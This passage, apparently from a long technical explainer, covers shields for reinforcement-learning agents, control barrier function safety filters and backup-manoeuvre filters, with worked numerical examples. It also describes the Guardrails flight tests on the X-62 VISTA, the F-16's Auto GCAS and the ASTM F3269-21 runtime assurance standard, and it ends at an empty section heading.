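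With a lookahead of 15 moves, the shielded agent won about 96% of its games after training, compared with 54% for the unshielded agent. The shielded agent never lost through a collision, but a player can also lose by eating its apples more slowly than its opponent, which presumably explains the other 4%.

As with set propagation, a limited lookahead weakens the guarantee, because the agent may enter a state from which it can't avoid a violation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, at a simulated crossroads, the agent preferred a more rewarding but less safe route whenever the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer. Könighofer and colleagues still chose a limited lookahead because, over an unlimited period, errors in the model can add up and the probability of a violation is often one, which would make every action look equally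 bad.

Running a shield at every step can require a lot of computation even when it rarely intervenes. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with five neural networks that steered a simulated particle around obstacles. None had collided in 100 random trials, yet a verification tool found inputs that would make each one behave unsafely. In another test without a shield, the networks had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. The shield reduced these to zero and changed 5% to 11% of actions, but its computing overhead was 31 to 40 times.

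One way to avoid most of the shield's computation is to verify the network in advance, one region of inputs at a time, and run the shield only in regions where the proof fails. This preserves the safety guarantee, but engineers have to repeat the proofs whenever they retrain the network.

### When the sensors do not reveal the state

So far the shield has had access to the plant's exact state. Without that, it can keep a list of every state consistent with the observations and actions so far, and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) calls this list the *belief support*. For rules that require the agent to reach a goal while avoiding certain states, it proves that safety depends only on which states are on the list, not on how likely each one is. The designer therefore needs to know which transitions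 are possible, but not their probabilities.

In the small tank, suppose the valve is closed and the gauge cannot distinguish level 3 from level 4. The agent may open the valve at 3 but not at 4, so the shield makes it keep the valve closed. If the gauge cannot distinguish level 1 from level 4, the agent must open the valve in one case and keep it closed in the other, so no action is safe at both levels. The shield has to prevent this ambiguity from arising. A poor sensor therefore restricts the agent's choices and may mean that no shield exists.

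It also makes the computation much larger, because a tank with 54 states has about 18 quadrillion possible lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel, which is faster.

### Rules that change during operation

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each new obstacle adds a rule. Computing a shield in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, since a grid of just 400 squares, any of which may be blocked, has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. Recomputing the shield from scratch whenever an obstacle appears may take too long.

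In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues compute one shield for each square in advance, as if only that square were blocked. When the robot detects which squares are blocked, the program allows only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit.

Combining the lists is not quite enough, because rules that can each be enforced alone may conflict. In the tank with the larger valve, for example, a shield can prevent overflow by keeping the valve closed, or prevent the tank from running dry by keeping it open, but no shield can do both. The program therefore repeats the deletion procedure on the combined lists to remove states that have become dead ends. This is faster than starting afresh because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

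The robot can also see only a limited distance. The shield treats everything beyond that distance as a wall, so it permits only movements that the robot can continue forever within the area it sees. As the robot moves, the program looks for a new shield based on what the robot now sees. If the robot's current state isn't safe under the new shield, the old one stays in force, which is safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

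The researchers simulated a robot with three state variables (two for position and one for heading) that chose among five speeds and 17 turning rates. They ran 70 random navigation problems on each of three grids, and the robot never hit anything. Preparation took just over three minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and computing it from scratch took up to five times as long.

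The simulated robot's time step is only a tenth of a second, so a physical robot running at that pace would have to wait for the update or continue under the old shield. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues describe as a known problem with shields.

### Where the model comes from

A shield requires a model of the environment, but reinforcement learning is most attractive when nobody has a good one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback of their method but argue that it is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the state, something has to specify which actions are safe in which states.

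They also point out that the model can be much simpler than the environment, because it needs only the details that matter for safety and may exaggerate what can happen. The tank's model leaves out energy use, which the agent has to learn about. Actuator limits supply part of such a model, because the size of the valve limits how fast water can enter, whatever the agent does. The rate at which people draw water needs a separate bound, perhaps from the width of the outlet pipe. But if the designer exaggerates too much, for example by allowing for 3 units per step in the tank when the true maximum is 2, they will conclude that no shield exists.

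Another reply is to learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and builds a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. The shield is safe with high confidence, but not with certainty. With few samples, the ranges are wide and the shield has to be strict. In the paper's experiments, the agent's reward rose as the number of samples grew. Collecting samples on a real machine may mean acting before there is a shield.

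*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines these stages. Its method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, and works without a simulator. The agent explores under a shield based on current estimates of those probabilities, and the program updates the estimates and the shield as data arrive. *ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model. It gives the agent a risk budget, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur from its current state onwards, and keeps this budget approximately balanced from one step to the next. Its guarantee is correspondingly weaker, since it limits expected cost only approximately and cannot rule out a violation in any particular run.

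## Correcting continuous commands within actuator limits

A shield can test every action on a short list, but a throttle or a rudder can take any value within its range. For such commands, engineers use a safety filter, which sends the safe command closest to the learned controller's output.

### The closest permitted command

Many filters rely on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The function h = d − v²/(2b), for the vehicle approaching a wall, is one example. Nagumo's theorem only requires that h not fall at the boundary of the set. A filter that acted only there would have to go from full throttle to full brakes in an instant, so engineers impose a condition throughout the safe set:

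rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. This lets h fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller. If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, and a margin of 5 metres by at most 5. A margin that obeys this rule can approach zero but never drop below it.

At each step the filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

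minimise (u − request)², subject to the barrier condition and −b ≤ u ≤ a.

With several actuators, the filter minimises a weighted sum of the squared changes to their commands. If the commands enter the plant's equations linearly, as forces usually do, the barrier condition is a linear inequality and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard algorithms solve quickly. According to *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), controllers of this form have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

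For the vehicle, the barrier condition simplifies to u ≤ b(γh/v − 1). The table gives the highest acceleration this condition permits at 10 m/s, with acceleration and braking both limited to 5 m/s². These values come from the formula, not from a published source.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Highest acceleration, γ = 1 (m/s²) | Highest acceleration, γ = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 |
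| 15 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 12 | −4 | −3 |
| 10 | −5 | −5 |

With γ = 1 the vehicle has to start braking 20 metres from the wall, and with γ = 2 it can wait until 15 metres but must then brake more sharply. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a common trade-off between a gradual response that begins well inside the safe set and an abrupt one close to its boundary.

### When the brakes are too weak for the rule

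In this example the optimisation always has a solution, because full braking satisfies the barrier condition whenever h is zero or more. With many other sensible-looking rules, the optimisation can have no solution.

The 2016 paper applies barrier functions to adaptive cruise control, using the rule of thumb that the following distance in metres must be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second, a headway of 1.8 seconds. In a simulation, the car caught up with a slower one and kept the required headway. However, its acceleration and braking exceeded typical comfort limits, because the barrier function was designed as if the wheels could deliver any force. The paper then develops a refined barrier function for limited forces.

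In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the barrier condition can require more braking than the vehicle can deliver (the figures here are again calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results). Suppose the designer requires a headway of one second, so that h = d − v. The rate of change of h is −v − u, which must not be negative at the boundary, so the vehicle has to brake at v metres per second squared or more. At 10 metres per second, it would have to brake at 10 m/s², but its brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². No command satisfies both the barrier condition and the actuator limit, so the optimisation has no solution. These brakes can enforce the rule only at speeds up to 5 metres per second.

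Braking as hard as possible whenever this happens may not stop the vehicle in time. At 10 metres per second it would just work, since the vehicle needs exactly the 10 metres it has. If the learned controller instead holds a speed of 20 metres per second and γ is 1, the filter starts braking 40 metres from the wall and reaches the limit of the brakes at 33 metres, when the speed is 19 metres per second. The optimisation then has no solution, although the vehicle is still 14 metres further from the wall than the headway rule requires. The vehicle now needs 36 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 5.5 metres per second (12 mph). With the stopping-distance barrier, it would have started braking at 60 metres and stopped in time.

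Using the distance alone as the barrier, h = d, is no better. Its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the command, so the filter cannot enforce the barrier condition by adjusting the command. Engineers often fix this with a *high-order* barrier function, which applies the barrier condition twice. For the vehicle, the first application gives v ≤ kd for some positive k, which requires a headway of at least 1/k seconds. The new barrier therefore has the same problem with weak brakes. The 2016 paper acknowledges that its construction for such cases may fail when commands are limited, and describes how to design barriers for them as an open question.

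The usual workarounds are to clamp the filter's output to the actuator limits or to relax the safety condition until the optimisation has a solution. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that either change loses the formal guarantee. Their own filter, which they tested in simulation, has no actuator limits in its optimisation. They instead tuned it so that its commands stayed within reasonable bounds.

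### Checking that a solution exists

With only one barrier condition, a program can quickly check whether any permitted command satisfies it. The program assumes each actuator is at whichever limit helps most and adds up the effects. If the total is too small, no permitted command satisfies the condition. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, extend this test to actuators that also have rate limits. For example, a control surface that turns at up to 2 radians per second can move only 0.02 radians in a hundredth of a second, so the test uses that narrower range around its current position.

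Their method then finds the best command in a limited number of steps. Suppose two equally effective actuators must together supply 4 more units of correction, but the first can add only 1.5. The method first assigns 2 units to each, then fixes the first at 1.5 and gives the second 2.5. If the original request was within the limits, the method needs at most as many passes as there are actuators.

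A general-purpose solver instead repeats its calculation until the answer seems accurate enough. If it stops without an answer, engineers may not know whether the problem had no solution or the solver failed. Autenrieb and colleagues compared the methods on 2,560 random problems, of which 1,920 had solutions. One general-purpose solver failed on seven of the solvable problems, all close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve. The new method correctly determined whether each problem had a solution. With 32 actuators, it took about 0.05 milliseconds, a tenth of the time the general-purpose solvers needed.

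They also simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces and an angle-of-attack limit of about 14 degrees. The flight controller was told to reach 22 degrees. Without the filter, the aircraft overshot to almost 24 degrees, while with the filter it stayed within the limit at every sample. The filter changed the command at 1,088 of 2,200 steps, and a solution existed at every step. Autenrieb and colleagues caution that a solution at one moment does not guarantee one later. For example, the vehicle with the headway rule had a solution at every step until it was 33 metres from the wall.

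For a lasting guarantee, engineers must check every state the filter is meant to allow. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this before operation for linear plants that may have several safety constraints. These constraints can conflict. For example, an obstacle ahead may require a car to brake at 3 m/s² or more, while a car close behind requires it to brake at 2 m/s² or less. When all the constraints act on the same command, each sets a lower or an upper bound on it. Some command satisfies them all if the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound, with the actuator's limits counted among the bounds.

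For a linear plant with linear constraints, these comparisons define a flat-sided region of states. A standard calculation checks whether this region contains every state in which the filter must work, and it can also find suitable values of γ or show that none exist. If the check succeeds and the designer weights the actuators suitably, the filter reduces to a clamp whose limits vary with the state. Such a clamp is simple enough to run on almost any processor.

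### Filters built on a backup manoeuvre

Finding a barrier function that works within the actuator limits is much harder for nonlinear plants. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls verifying one "notoriously challenging", especially when the limits are tight. Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by using a safe set defined implicitly by simulating a backup manoeuvre.

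A *backup control barrier function* turns this simulation into a filter. At each step, the program simulates the backup from the plant's current state and applies a barrier condition to the safety margin at many points along the simulated path and at its end. With suitable values of γ, the optimisation always has a solution while the plant is inside the safe set, because the backup's own command meets all these conditions and respects the actuator limits.

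The drawback is the amount of computation. To apply the conditions, the program must calculate how a small change in the present state would shift every later point on the path. With n state variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations at each step, or 72 equations for eight variables and 182 for 13. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* that this may be too much for an aircraft's computer, and that certification requirements may rule out solving a large optimisation problem in flight.

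A much cheaper method is to *blend* the requested command with the backup's:

command sent = (1 − λ) × request + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far inside the safe set and equals 1 at its boundary, where the backup takes over completely and keeps the plant inside. If each actuator has its own fixed range and both commands stay within these ranges, so does every blend of the two. The program must still simulate the backup to find the margin, but it solves no optimisation problem and needs only the n equations for the path itself.

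Blending can make a plant oscillate when the two controllers work against each other. In a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, a cart's main controller constantly accelerated towards a boundary while the backup braked. The cart reached the boundary and oscillated there. To prevent this, they derive an explicit formula for the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions. In the same simulation, using this λ removed the oscillation and gave the same result as the full optimisation. A plant with several actuators may still lose some performance, because the best correction may not be a mixture of the request and the backup command. For example, the best correction might change only the rudder, while the backup also changes the throttle.

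A *predictive filter* searches for a whole plan instead. The plan's first command must be as close as possible to the request, and the remaining commands must bring the plant into a known safe set without breaking a constraint. The filter stores each safe plan and falls back on it if it finds no new one, as Black-Box Simplex does, but it can also adjust an unsafe request rather than reject it.

Suppose the vehicle is 11.5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and the learned controller requests an acceleration of 5 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. Accelerating and then braking fully would take 12.05 metres, so a Simplex monitor would reject the request and brake fully. A predictive filter could allow an acceleration of about 2.4 m/s² and store a plan to brake fully afterwards. One step later, however, the vehicle would be on the boundary of its safe set, and full braking would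 be the only option left. Because the filter stays as close as it can to the current request, its next intervention can be abrupt. The designer can soften it by also penalising sudden changes within the plan.

Other recent work tries to make backup-based filters less restrictive or less dependent on perfect information. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of several backup barrier functions, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set during operation. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses plants whose state the filter can only estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the filter simulates its backup from the wrong starting point and may approve a manoeuvre that the plant cannot complete.

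### Guardrails on a modified F-16

The most demanding flight test of blending so far used the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing autonomous flight software. Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to install their filter, Guardrails, on the aircraft. They flew 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

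Guardrails supervised human pilots in these tests, not an AI. VISTA can also fly under an AI's control, and the filter's proof applies to requests from either source. But a learned controller might change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick, or combine them in ways that no pilot tried, so it would still be useful to test the filter with one in flight.

Guardrails predicted the aircraft's motion with a simplified model of eight variables: roll, pitch and heading angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. The load factor is the force the pilot feels, in multiples of normal weight, and is 1 g in steady level flight. The model assumes the aircraft is a point mass, there is no wind and the nose points exactly where the aircraft is going. It takes airspeed as given because Guardrails did not control it. The two commands are a roll rate and a load factor,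 and the modelled aircraft approaches each commanded value smoothly after a short lag.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction was shorter, to take the aircraft away from a boundary. At a bank angle φ and speed V, the turn has a radius of V²/(g tan φ), so doubling the speed makes the turn four times as wide. Holding altitude in the turn requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at a bank of 60 degrees and about 3.9 g at 75.

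At each step, Guardrails simulated this turn and found the smallest safety margin along it. It then set the weight in the blending formula to

λ = e^(−β × margin),

where β is a positive number. If the backup has half the weight at some margin, it has a quarter at twice that margin and an eighth at three times. Singletary and colleagues tuned the backup in simulation and with the help of pilots, who told them how the aircraft's behaviour felt.

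The first test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested much more than 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than the limit, but the measured load factor exceeded it by a fraction of a g.

The next limits were an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. He kept some control throughout because λ never reached 1. When he turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly, so he could leave freely.

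In the third test, the pilot flew straight at a *geofence*, an invisible boundary in the airspace. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds, the pilot tried aggressively to roll towards the forbidden side. With λ close to 1, the aircraft barely responded and stayed on course.

Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended towards the geofence to reach it and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while commanding 1 to 3 g to keep it above the floor. In another, with all three kinds of limit in force, the pilot turned hard towards the geofence for a second time while lowering the nose. When he pulled up sharply at the floor, Guardrails let him climb but held its load-factor command to 4 g. The final test lasted ten minutes and included several such manoeuvres.

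Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. This is strong evidence that a blended filter can work on a fast aircraft with simplified equations, but 14 tests are too few to establish a very low failure rate. The floor was also more than three miles up, so going below it would have broken a test rule without causing a crash.

The tests revealed two weaknesses in the blend. The aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot was pushing against an altitude limit, and control shifted rapidly between the pilot's command and the backup's as λ fluctuated, much as in the cart simulation. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this with a more aggressive backup, or by giving the backup more weight near the boundary, but they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control there.

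Guardrails also started to act relatively far above the floor, which restricted the pilot more than safety required. A better backup manoeuvre or a different weighting might help. But to give the pilot more control away from the floor and reduce oscillation near it, the backup's weight would have to rise more steeply, which would leave the pilot less control at the boundary.

### Why a clamp nearly worked for g but not for altitude

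Guardrails limited the load factor by clamping the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. This clamp is an *input limit* because it restricts what the controller may send, while the altitude floor is a *state limit*, which restricts where the aircraft may be.

The clamp nearly sufficed because the load factor settles at whatever value the controller commands. In the model, its rate of change is

(commanded load factor − actual load factor)/τ,

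where τ is the lag. If the actual value is 4 g and the command is no more than 4 g, the actual value cannot rise. The load factor behaves like the heated room, and a fixed cap on the command is also a cap on the result.

The real aircraft exceeded the limit because its response is more complicated than this equation. Suppose it overshoots each sudden change by 5%. A jump in the command from 1 g to 4 g would then briefly produce 4.15 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin below the limit, and in this example capping the command at 3.85 g would be enough. They could instead treat the load factor as a state limit and model the actuators in more detail, but they chose the clamp because it greatly simplified the design.

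Clamping the load factor could not enforce the altitude floor. A steady 0.9 g is well within the permitted range, but it makes the aircraft accelerate downwards at about a tenth of the rate of a falling object. Starting in level flight at 21,000 feet, the aircraft would pass through the 18,700-foot floor in about 40 seconds. Raising the minimum to 1 g would not help, because an aircraft already descending needs more than 1 g to level out, and it would also stop the pilot from lowering the nose at the ceiling. Altitude and distance to the geofence, like the distance a cart travels, accumulate the effects of earlier commands, so both limits needed a safe set based on how the aircraft could recover.

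### Quantities outside the constraints

A filter protects only the quantities that the designer includes in its constraints. In some of the VISTA tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the model did not track. Singletary and colleagues suggest that further limits on pitch and angle of attack might prevent this.

Choi (2025) shows in *When are safety filters safe?* that a barrier-based filter can satisfy its constraint at every moment while another part of the plant's state grows without limit. Suppose, for example, that a filter only has to keep a pole balanced on a cart within five degrees of vertical, and the learned controller keeps pushing the pole towards that limit. To hold the pole at five degrees, the cart must keep accelerating at about 0.86 m/s² in the direction of the lean. After a minute it would be travelling at more than 50 metres per second, with the pole still within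 its limit. Long before that, a real cart would reach the end of its track or the top speed of its motor, and the pole would fall. To prevent this, the designer has to add the cart's speed and position to the constraints and compute a new safe set, so that the filter straightens the pole while the cart still has room to do so.

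## Building runtime assurance into aircraft

The US Air Force has had a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in its F-16s since 2014. The controller in this case is the pilot, and Auto GCAS takes over at the last moment to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Fighter pilots can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

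In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its web page *Auto GCAS* that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

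### One manoeuvre, simulated over a map

Auto GCAS is a Simplex switch whose safe set is implicit. The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights and finds its position by GPS. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain around and ahead of it, plus a buffer. The pilot keeps control as long as the predicted path clears the terrain and buffer. When it no longer does, the system warns the pilot and, if the pilot does not respond, rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

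The roll can use as much height as the pull. An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 400 knots loses about 585 feet every second. If it needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses 1,170 feet before it starts to pull up, and a steady 5 g pull takes roughly another 1,670 feet. So the system has to act at about 2,840 feet above the ground, plus its buffer. In a 30-degree dive at the same speed, the pull alone needs only about 470 feet. These figures are calculated assuming constant speed, not taken from flight tests.

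The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, so it rolls and pulls up even when the pilot could escape by turning along a valley. Using a single manoeuvre let engineers verify it in advance and leaves the onboard computer little to calculate. Pilots also recognise it from their training, which Hobbs and colleagues say made them more willing to accept it. Less powerful aircraft may not climb steeply enough to clear a mountain, so experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres. These designs commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then use it.

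Auto GCAS continues the recovery until the aircraft's course clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. It does this without a manual reset, because the pilot may be unconscious.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers gave the collision avoidance system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Point of Recovery*, an air force magazine article by Shapiro, explains what each requirement covers.

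"Do no harm" means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot, or put either in danger. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the rules that follow from this. Auto GCAS must not act when the aircraft is refuelling a few yards from another, or when it is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack to pull up. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, and the system must stay inactive if a component it depends on has failed. For example, if the navigation unit wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, a "recovery" could roll it over and pull it into the ground. MCAS caused two crashes partly because it lacked such a check.

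"Do not interfere" means pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight and hold close formation without the system activating. It must also stay inactive during landings.

Each of these rules leaves some situation in which Auto GCAS won't prevent a crash. The argument for accepting these gaps is that pilots can switch the system off if it bothers them. During development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of these crashes but annoys a third of pilots so much that they disable it, while another would prevent 90% and everyone leaves it on. If the risk is the same for all pilots, the first design would prevent only about 65% of these crashes.

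### Measuring a nuisance in seconds

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors. Each pilot started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, then rated the timing, the anxiety it caused and how aggressive the recovery was.

The researchers expressed the results as *time available*, which is how much longer the recovery could have waited. At zero, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

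In the 60-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 880 feet of clearance. An automatic recovery that would clear the ground by 1,500 feet is therefore a nuisance by this definition, even though it is safe. The definition also limits how much error the system can tolerate, because a large buffer for wrong terrain heights or a slow roll would push the activation above the 1.5-second limit. Better maps and navigation let designers reduce the buffer without taking more risk.

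Pilots can choose between two levels of protection because no single buffer suits every flight. The "norm" mode has enough buffer for most flying, while the "min" mode shrinks the buffer for very low flight and so gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch increased pilots' trust in the system.

Flight tests checked for both unwanted activations and missed ones. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes an engineer who could see dirt kicked up from the desert floor without the system activating. Shapiro reports that by the time the tests ended in 2010, the aircraft had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If those were independent trials under realistic conditions, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 fails. That is very good for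 a backup that a pilot may never need, but it would be far from sufficient for a system that acted many times an hour and caused a crash whenever it failed.

### Pilots saved, and a crash in Taiwan

By May 2016, Auto GCAS was on more than 600 F-16s and the air force had counted four saves. Later totals are higher but come from undated pages. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. It must date from 2019 or later, because it mentions the system's move to the F-35 that year. Lockheed Martin lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both pilot totals already exceed the ten lives that, according to Shapiro, the air force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

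AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The totals above can't confirm this because they include saves but not any crashes of aircraft fitted with the system.

On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS disappeared off the island's east coast during night training. According to the government watchdog's findings, summarised in Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash*, the navigation system malfunctioned and the pilot switched to following the lead aircraft by eye. He lost sight of it in cloud, became disoriented and crashed. The watchdog urged the air force to speed up installation of Auto GCAS, but noted that it would not have directly addressed a navigation failure.

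It's hard to say whether Auto GCAS would have saved him. Disorientation is one of the main dangers it was built for. But it relies on data about the aircraft's position and orientation, and if the fault had affected that data, the "do no harm" rule would probably have kept the system inactive when he needed it.

Fitting a backup to an existing aircraft can also be slow, because the backup needs a way to move the controls. Taiwan's defence minister said the older jets have analogue flight controls that need modification first, TVBS News reported. In May 2026, the air force expected to finish the whole fleet by the end of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *F-16 collision avoidance system to go fully operational in 2028* (2026). Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans for such a system on airliners in the near future.

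### ASTM F3269-21, step by step

Auto GCAS took nearly three decades of research to address one kind of accident. A company that wants to put a neural network in a delivery drone needs a more general method, and the 2021 edition of ASTM's standard, F3269-21, provides one. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft, but it may also suit parts of piloted aircraft.

The standard divides a system into *assured* and *unassured* parts. A part is assured if there is enough evidence that its makers developed it with acceptable rigour. The unassured part is the *complex function*, such as a learned controller or a component from the car industry whose source code is unavailable. It can also be a person, such as the pilot in the standard's ground-collision example. The assured parts around it are an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function, ASTM's name for a backup controller.

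The designer first works out what happens if the complex function fails. Under usual aviation practice, a function whose failure could be catastrophic must meet development assurance level A, the strictest. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that in that case the four surrounding parts must meet level A, but the complex function doesn't have to. This saves effort only if the four parts are much simpler than the function they guard.

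Next comes *coverage*, the range of conditions in which the protection works. For each recovery function, the designer works out where it can keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor, where it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

(all conditions covered by some recovery function) ∩ (all conditions covered by some monitor),

where ∩ means that both must hold. Suppose a drone's height monitor works up to 120 metres, and its only recovery function, a climb followed by a hover, works in winds of up to 12 metres per second. The drone is covered below 120 metres in winds below 12 metres per second. The designer must either develop more monitors and recovery functions or forbid flight outside that range.

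The formula can overstate coverage when monitors check for different hazards. If one monitor checks height over a whole town and another checks a geofence over only half of it, the formula counts the whole town as covered, although nothing checks the geofence in the other half. A designer can avoid this by calculating coverage separately for each hazard. Nagarajan and colleagues' wording is stricter than the formula, because it requires every point to have a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery.

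The designer then sets two boundaries. Crossing the outer one, the *predefined bounds*, counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. At the inner one, the *trigger threshold*, the monitor hands control to the recovery function. The gap between them must be wide enough to cover every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Suppose the drone must stay above 30 metres and can descend at 6 metres per second. Its height reading may be 0.2 seconds old, the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the motors take 0.5 seconds to respond. Together, these delays let the drone descend 4.8 metres before it begins to slow. If it then slows at 3 metres per second squared, it descends another 6 metres. The trigger threshold must therefore be at least 40.8 metres, and nearly half of the 10.8-metre margin comes from delays. Faster-responding motors or a fresher height reading would let the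 learned controller fly lower before the monitor triggers, without any change to the network.

The *input manager* must reject impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compare independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft behaves. If GPS shows a fast climb while the air pressure stays constant, one of them is wrong. The *safety monitor* must use only data that has passed these checks, and it must always select exactly one source of commands. If several monitors give conflicting recommendations, an arbitrator must choose between them. The *switch* must respond only to the monitor and change over without a harmful jolt. The *recovery function* must be ready when the monitor selects it and must keep the aircraft within the predefined bounds.

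Finally, the designer writes all of this into the specification of the aircraft, or other larger system containing the complex function, and verifies it by ordinary engineering methods. The revised edition also aims to let companies update the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

### What the standard leaves to the designer

ASTM does not specify how to prove that a recovery function works, how large the margins should be or how an arbitrator should choose. Hardware and software integration is outside the scope, as are cases where two runtime assurance systems compete to control the same output. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between several monitors and the special needs of piloted aircraft as subjects for further work.

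The standard is also much less strict about usefulness than about safety. It requires ("shall") that the aircraft stay within its bounds, but only recommends ("should") an acceptable false alarm rate and the avoidance of rapid switching. A drone that abandons half of its deliveries could therefore comply. By contrast, the developers of Auto GCAS, who had to satisfy pilots, ranked non-interference above preventing the crash.

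A blended filter such as Guardrails is hard to fit to the standard, which requires the switch to have exactly one source at all times, because the filter sends a mixture of two commands. A designer could perhaps present the whole filter as the recovery function, but would then have to show that its output stays safe whatever the learned controller contributes.

The role of people in runtime assurance is also inconsistent. In the ground-collision example, the pilot is considered unassured, because a licence does not fully address human failures. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with an automatic recovery function as its first backup and the pilot as its second. A pilot may well be the best backup available, but tests of MCAS showed that designers can't count on a pilot to react within half a second.

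What counts as safe also depends on the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center's design for an unmanned cargo aircraft, another of the standard's examples, uses runtime assurance to enforce a geofence around unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses the fence, the system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area, which protects people on the ground but may mean losing the aircraft.

### A neural network on the taxiway

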